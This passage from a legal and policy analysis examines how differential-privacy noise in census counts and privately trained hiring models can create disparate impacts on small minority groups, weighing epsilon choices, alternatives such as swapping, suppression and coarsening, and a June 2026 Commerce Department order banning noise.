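The Florida claimants faced the same problem with imputation. Their opponents argued that imputation could only have added people to Florida's count. In the University of South Florida College Republicans' *Consolidated Response in Opposition to Defendants' and Intervenors' Motions to Dismiss* (2026), the claimants replied that this was true only compared with counting nobody at an address that had not responded. They said the right baseline was the number of people actually living there, and an estimate could fall below that number.

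The choice of baseline matters less at Title VII's first step, because the claimant compares two groups under the same practice, not one group before and after a change. If a hiring model with privacy noise selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the applicants do not have to show what a model without noise would have done. They need that comparison only if they want to attribute the disparity to the noise. A challenge to a change of method would be more open to a dispute over baselines, like the one now before the Supreme Court in the *Montgomery County* case.

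### Noise and the rule that uses it

An error of 14 people in a published count does no harm until somebody uses the count. If a district loses its whole grant because its published count is below a cutoff, the agency that published it can blame the grant programme's cutoff, while the programme's administrators can blame the noise the agency added.

The Alabama judges doubted that the state could blame the Census Bureau for its trouble in drawing districts. Alabama's constitution let the legislature conduct its own count if the federal one was not "full and satisfactory", and the judges considered the state's decision not to do so a main cause of the harm it alleged. This view was rather demanding, since a statewide count would be expensive and the state said it relied on the Bureau's figures.

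The Florida claimants had a better answer because Florida law requires the legislature to use the federal census. They argued that the legislature had no choice and so did not break the chain of causation between the Bureau and the voters. The same reasoning would help a claimant whose benefit depends automatically on a published count, but it would help much less if officials could use other evidence or make exceptions.

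A suit against the Bureau may also fail to change what federal programmes pay. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted a Bureau document stating that the Bureau does not distribute federal funds or decide how programmes use its data. The court also saw no reason to think that the programmes would change their payments if it ordered a new count. A claimant might therefore do better to sue the body that runs the programme, if a statute covers it. That body could soften the cutoff or average several years of figures, and a court could order it to do so without changing the census.

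The 1991 Act's exception for inseparable practices would seldom help a plaintiff against an agency and a separate programme, because an expert can calculate the noise's effect under different rules. It could help when one employer controls both the private training and the score cutoff.

The effect of noise that the employer adds itself is also easier to isolate. An expert could train the model with and without the noise, keep the same cutoff, and compare the selection rates. The comparison is fair only if the expert tunes both versions properly. The expert should also train each version several times, because two private models trained on the same records can produce different results.

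### Proving what the noise did

The Bureau does not reveal how much noise it added to a particular 2020 count, because anyone who knew could subtract it and recover the exact figure. Alabama complained that it could see the errors in the test data only because the Bureau had also published 2010 figures without the new noise. There would be no such figures for 2020. A plaintiff may not be able to get the exact counts through a court order either, because the Supreme Court has read the confidentiality provisions to "preclude all disclosure of raw census data".

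This makes it very hard for any one place to prove its case. Suppose a town's published count is 95, the cutoff is 100 and epsilon is 0.1. If nothing else is known about the town's size, the chance that its true count reached the cutoff is about 30%. At a published count of 99, the chance is about 45%. Laplace noise is equally likely to raise or lower a count, so a town with a published count below the cutoff probably did not qualify. Civil claimants normally have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, so the town would need other evidence, such as school or tax records.

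A large number of towns could prove much more. If 1,000 towns have a published count of 95 and nothing else is known about them, about 300 probably qualified. Nobody could say which 300, but disparate impact claims rely on statistics about groups. In *Essop*, the UK Supreme Court allowed claimants to prove that a practice was linked to a disadvantage without explaining why. An expert who knows epsilon can estimate how often members of each group lose a benefit because of the noise.

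It is harder to say whether any member of the group can sue. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin said that applicants who want a court order need to show only that they competed on unequal terms and intend to apply again. A town with an 18% risk of losing a benefit could argue that it competes on unequal terms with a larger town that has almost no risk. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama was less receptive to claims based on risk, but its case concerned the size of voting districts, and it ruled before the Census Bureau had released the redistricting figures.

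Applicants to a private employer have fewer of these problems. The employer can see the model's scores, and a court can order the employer to produce them. If the developer kept the training data, an expert could also use it to train 100 private models and 100 ordinary ones. Suppose 60 of the private models reject a particular applicant and only 10 of the ordinary ones do. That would be good evidence that privacy training raised the applicant's risk of rejection, though it could not prove that the employer's own model would have accepted the applicant without privacy training.

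## Privacy as a justification, and the alternatives to noise

If a claimant overcomes these obstacles and shows that privacy noise causes members of a protected group to lose jobs or benefits more often than others, the defendant must justify the noise. The claimant can still win by identifying a method that protects privacy with a smaller disparity. Most courts would probably accept privacy as a legitimate purpose, but they would find it harder to decide how much noise that purpose requires.

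### Whether privacy is a good enough reason

The Census Bureau can point to a clear legal duty under 13 U.S.C. 9 not to publish anything that would identify "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual". Its internal tests on the 2010 census also provide evidence that the danger of identification is real.

*The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos, 2024) explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit the personal data they use, keep it secure and build protection into their systems. The GDPR also requires them to process data fairly, which regulators take to include not discriminating. A European company that cites the GDPR as a reason for adding noise therefore has to consider this fairness requirement too.

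An American employer usually has no statute as direct as the Bureau's. Under Title VII, it must also show that a challenged practice is job-related, and noise that protects the people in the training data is unrelated to the job. The employer would probably defend the whole model by showing that its scores still predict performance. Privacy would then matter mainly at the last step, where the claimant would propose the same model with less noise and the employer would reply that this alternative serves its goal of predicting performance but not its goal of protecting privacy.

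A British court could weigh privacy against the disadvantage more openly. It might notice that the noise an employer adds to its data protects past workers, while new applicants bear the errors. In a census, the same residents get the protection and bear the errors, which makes the noise easier to justify.

### Why a duty of confidentiality does not settle epsilon

The census statute does not mention epsilon. Under the same wording, the Bureau swapped records for three censuses, tested epsilons of 4.5 and 12.2, and then adopted 19.61. According to Hart (2026), the Bureau's Michael Hawes said at a statistics conference in August 2026 that finding the best balance "is inherently a policy decision" (*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). Hart, who runs the non-profit Data Foundation, argued there that epsilon had long been a policy choice disguised as a technical one.

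Suppose a snooper knows the ethnicity of everyone in a town except one resident, and thinks that resident is equally likely to belong to a minority or not. After seeing the published count, the snooper can assign a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) to either answer. The table compares that limit with the risk that a town with a true count of 110 misses out on a benefit that requires a count of 100.

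| Epsilon | Highest certainty the snooper can reach | Chance that the town wrongly loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.002% |

Every row is a possible alternative to the others. If an alternative had to protect privacy exactly as well as the agency's choice, no claimant could propose a larger epsilon, and an agency could justify any amount of noise by choosing it. But if every larger epsilon counted as an alternative, a claimant could challenge any amount of noise by asking for slightly less.

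A more workable test would compare the loss of privacy from each change with the reduction in errors. Raising epsilon from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the snooper's limit by 10 percentage points and almost eliminates the town's risk, while going from 0.5 to 1 raises the limit by another 11 points and barely reduces the risk further. On these figures, a claimant has a good case for 0.5 but a poor one for 1. That would change for a town with a count of 102, which still has an 18% risk at an epsilon of 0.5.

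Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, a claimant loses if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable. That reading would defeat nearly any proposal to raise epsilon, since people can reasonably disagree about what privacy is worth.

Claimants would do better to propose alternatives that keep the total epsilon the same. Suppose an agency has a total epsilon of 0.6 and assigns 0.1 to the table that decides the benefit and 0.5 to a table of how people travel to work. Swapping the two shares cuts the town's risk from 18% to 0.3%. A snooper could learn more about ethnicity and less about travel, but the overall limit on what they could learn would not change. The travel counts would become five times as noisy, so the agency could still object if another programme depends on them.

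Other alternatives leave the privacy budget unchanged. A developer can tune a private model properly, and a benefit programme can replace a hard cutoff with an estimated probability that a place qualifies. A defendant who refused such a change would need a reason other than privacy, such as cost or a statute that fixes the cutoff.

A defendant with a very large epsilon has a different problem, which is that the mathematical guarantee is too weak to justify the noise. At an epsilon of 19.61, the formula's upper limit on the snooper's certainty is almost 100%. According to Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, rather than to obtain a strong mathematical guarantee. Such an agency should justify its noise by showing that it stops realistic attacks.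 The claimant could then ask whether slightly less noise would also stop them.

### Giving small groups less noise

An agency could reduce the greater damage noise does to small counts by adding less noise to them, but this would weaken privacy for the people counted. Suppose a town has 2,000 residents in group A and 20 in group B, and the agency publishes both counts with an epsilon of 0.1. Raising group B's epsilon to 1 would cut the standard deviation of its noise from 71% of the count to 7%, but a snooper could then be 73% certain about a member of group B, compared with 52% for a member of group A.

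Making the two counts equally accurate in percentage terms would require an epsilon of 10 for group B, which would let the snooper be more than 99.99% certain. Group B's members, who are already easy to pick out in the town, would have almost no protection.

The remedy also raises legal and technical difficulties. An agency that sets epsilon by race treats people differently because of race. It could instead use a neutral rule and set epsilon by the size of a count, but if the amount of noise depended on the true count, it would reveal something about that count. The agency would have to base the rule on older or public figures.

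Some communities might still accept a small rise in the risk of identification in exchange for more accurate counts. A tribe that loses funding because of a bad count might do so, although its members may not all agree. The Bureau's separate branch for American Indian and Alaska Native areas was a milder remedy, since it improved the counts by changing which areas the program measured directly.

### Who is exposed when there is no noise

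Removing noise can also have unequal effects. Researchers usually measure privacy risk with a membership inference attack, in which someone uses a model's output to try to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the data came from a study of addiction treatment.

In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) defined a group's risk as twice the attacker's success rate minus one, so random guessing gives 0% and perfect guessing gives 100%. They ran hundreds of training experiments with different records left out and chose the best attack threshold for each record. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the most and least exposed groups. The private models used an epsilon of 10.

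| Data set | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with a different cap for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adult (income) | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Law (law school records) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

DP-SGD narrowed the gap by roughly a third on every data set but never closed it. The gaps between groups of people are small, though. On Adult, a 0.42-point gap in risk means the attacker's success rate differed between groups by only 0.21 points. The largest gap, on MNIST, was between digits rather than people. These results are better evidence that exposure is unequal than that the inequality does much harm.

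The result also depends on the attack. When Yang and colleagues used an older attack on MNIST, with a single threshold for every record, DP-SGD appeared to widen the gap slightly, from 2.45 to 2.63 points. They argue that such attacks underestimate the risk because they average over people whose exposure varies widely. That is plausible, but a court comparing two privacy methods would need to know which attack each side's expert had used.

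A group's size does not fully determine its exposure. Yang and colleagues found that a model leaks more about groups whose records have a larger influence on training, so they tightened the cap on gradients for those groups. The change lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the two image sets and by almost nothing on the others. It did not generally make the less exposed groups worse off. But a tighter cap limits what the model learns from a group, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct existing unfairness in the model's predictions.

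Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, attacked each subgroup in ten versions of six data sets, plus one artificial set. Differential privacy reliably reduced the attacks' success, but for some subgroups, often under-represented ones, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing. They cite earlier studies in which under-represented groups were often easier to attack. A developer who removes the noise to restore a small group's accuracy can therefore reduce that group's privacy.

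They also found that methods for making models fairer do not always increase exposure. The effect depends on the method, the type of model and the size of the subgroup. An employer therefore shouldn't be able to reject a less discriminatory model by claiming that it would leak more data without testing that claim.

Title VII would probably not allow a claim over the exposure alone, because it covers employment decisions. But if a claimant proposes removing the noise, a court should count the privacy that members of the claimant's own group would lose against that alternative.

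### Swapping, suppression and coarsening

An agency can also protect people without differential privacy. Suppose 50 members of a small minority live in four blocks of a town. The table shows what the agency might publish under each method. The noise is one possible draw at an epsilon of 0.5.

| Method | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Sum of published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 41 | 50 |
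| Noise | 5 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 49 |
| Swapping one household | 5 | 0 | 4 | 41 | 50 |
| Suppressing counts below 5 | Blank | Blank | Blank | 41 | 41 |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Merging the blocks | – | – | – | – | 50 |

#### Swapping

In the example, the agency swaps the only minority household in block 2 with a household in block 1 that is similar except for race. The town's total stays exact, but the data no longer show a minority household in block 2, and readers cannot tell that anything has changed. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, uses a similar case, the only Asian American household on its block.

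Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, proved that swapping causes larger expected errors in places whose racial makeup differs more from that of the whole population. Exchanging households with the wider population tends to make an unusual place look more typical. Swapping also targets people with rare combinations of traits, who are more likely to belong to minorities.

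In their experiments, differential privacy and swapping were about equally accurate for minority groups, but differential privacy gave a stronger privacy guarantee. When they simulated an attack that linked swapped records to outside data, minorities made up a disproportionate share of the people identified. The exact comparison depends on epsilon and on how many records the agency swaps. Still, the accuracy result agrees with what Kenny and colleagues found in the census, so a claimant would have trouble presenting swapping as a less discriminatory alternative.

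#### Suppression

Suppression withholds figures, usually those below a threshold. Readers can see which figures are missing, and the rest are exact, but small groups lose far more of their data than large ones. In the example, nine people disappear from the local figures, while a majority with hundreds of members in every block would lose nobody.

Hiding one count can also force the agency to hide another. If the agency hid only block 1, a reader could recover its count by subtracting the other three from the town's total. The agency would have to hide a second block too, even if that block's count was large enough to publish. For someone trying to prove discrimination, a blank may be worse than a noisy figure, because an expert can adjust for known noise but can do little with a missing group.

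#### Coarsening

Coarsening makes figures less detailed by rounding them, giving ranges or merging places and categories. Rounding can produce errors that are all in the same direction. If 100 neighbourhoods each have four members of a minority and an agency rounds to the nearest 10, it publishes zero for every neighbourhood, and the published figures add up to 400 people too few. Noise added to the same counts would largely cancel out in the total, as long as the agency did not remove the negative results.

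Probabilistic rounding avoids this bias. The agency would round each 4 up to 10 with 40% probability and down to 0 otherwise, so the 100 neighbourhoods would add up to 400 on average. But the published figures would contain random errors, much as they do with noise.

Merging data from several places gives an exact total but hides where people live, which matters for drawing districts. Merging groups can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants from group C, 80% from group D and 60% of everyone else. If C and D have equal numbers of applicants and the published data combine them, their joint approval rate is 60%, the same as everyone else's, and the data no longer show the disparity against group C. K-anonymity, which often works by merging categories, distorted the hospital evidence that Xu and Zhang analysed.

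A claimant who proposes one of these methods therefore has to say what the figures will be used for. Merged blocks may be a good alternative for dividing money between towns but useless for drawing wards within a town.

### The June 2026 order

On 4 June 2026 the U.S. government banned noise in most of its census and economic statistics. The Department of Commerce's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes figures on national output and trade. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as "a last resort", when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would ruin a product's accuracy or usefulness. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*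 (2026).

The order does not change the law on confidentiality. It names accurate and objective information as the department's primary objective and declares noise inconsistent with its policies, but it does not explain why. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives as a reason that noise had led to concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics. Quinterno reports that officials also say advanced methods are hard to explain to the public. They also argue that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression more easily.

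The visibility argument is somewhat persuasive, especially against swapping. The accuracy argument is weaker, because publishing a zero for a block with four minority residents is also an error. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said the order meant that the Bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected". That is hard to reconcile with merging and withholding figures.

The ban covers more than differential privacy, because the Bureau also counts swapping as noise, along with synthetic data when they are the final protection for a published product. Probabilistic rounding is still allowed if officials approve it for a particular product, but not for the 2030 census. This distinction is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, since probabilistic rounding also adds random error to published figures.

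#### Warnings about minority data

The Census Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the data it publishes about small areas and population groups. An official at the August conference said that small groups have historically been the hardest to protect and the ones "who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance", according to notes that attendees gave to Talking Points Memo. That remark applies to noise as well as to coarsening and suppression.

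Accounts of the conference differ on how much data will disappear. Hart reports that officials said they would not discontinue any products, while Talking Points Memo reports that they confirmed entire data sets would disappear. Both could be right if the Bureau continues a survey but drops some of its detailed tables.

Five groups of researchers and data users warned of less privacy, less usable data or both in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). Quinterno expects small places to lose the most, and notes that 59% of North Carolina's incorporated municipalities have 2,500 or fewer residents. Georgetown CCF warns in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that the ban could reduce data on race and ethnicity. It adds that the ban coincides with other efforts to change how the government collects and publishes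 data on race, ethnicity and citizenship, including a possible citizenship question on the 2030 census.

The ban could also weaken discrimination cases that have nothing to do with privacy. EIG's *A new threat to economic data* explains that noise makes it possible to publish detailed figures on hiring and earnings by industry, place, sex and race. Claimants can use data like these to estimate the qualified labour pool, as the government did in *Hazelwood*. Noise can stay in these particular figures for now because agreements with about a dozen states require it.

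The results may be better for business statistics. BEA was about to adopt noise but now uses aggregation and rounding instead, which it says lets it publish more data. But the survey information it protects is about companies, so its experience is weak evidence of how small minorities will fare.

#### Where the order stands

In August 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had not set a release date for the one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of people and housing, because it was assessing the order's effects. It later scheduled them for 29 October. The five-year results, which cover places of every size, normally appear in December, but on 4 December the bureau said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027.

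The survey will not fully comply with the order until 2029. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial data in 2027 and make decisions in 2028. The noise will remain in the 2020 census figures because the order applies only to new products.

The order gives a claimant some evidence that noise was never necessary, since the department now says it can meet its legal duties without noise. But the order does not show that coarsening protects people equally well at the same level of detail, or that it treats minorities better. Coarsening that removes a small community's figures altogether could replace one disparity with a larger one.

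### Proposals from European law

Calvi and colleagues argue that European policymakers have treated privacy technology as a safeguard and overlooked the risks it creates. Their most practical proposal is to use data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR already requires before high-risk processing. In the assessment, an organisation would compare privacy methods for its intended use and consider how each affects different groups.

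The main benefit in a discrimination case would be a written record. If a company had compared several values of epsilon and recorded the results for each group, a court could see which alternatives it had rejected and why. However, Calvi and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the duty. It covers only personal data, and a trained model may not count as personal data unless attackers can extract people's records from it. It is often unclear who has to carry out the assessment, and the organisation does not have to consult the people affected.

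Calvi and colleagues also point out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, which may be impossible if another company has already removed the group data to protect privacy. They suggest that the information that providers give their customers could include their de-identification method. If that included epsilon and the type of noise, experts could make the corrections that Meta's secrecy now prevents.

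Their proposals for individual rights seem less promising. People would have the right to know when a company uses their devices for federated training, and to opt out. Calvi and colleagues concede that few people have the time or knowledge to use such rights, so they also recommend collective legal action. Opting out could even widen the model's accuracy gap. If members of a small group trusted the company less and opted out more often, the model would have fewer of their records to learn from.
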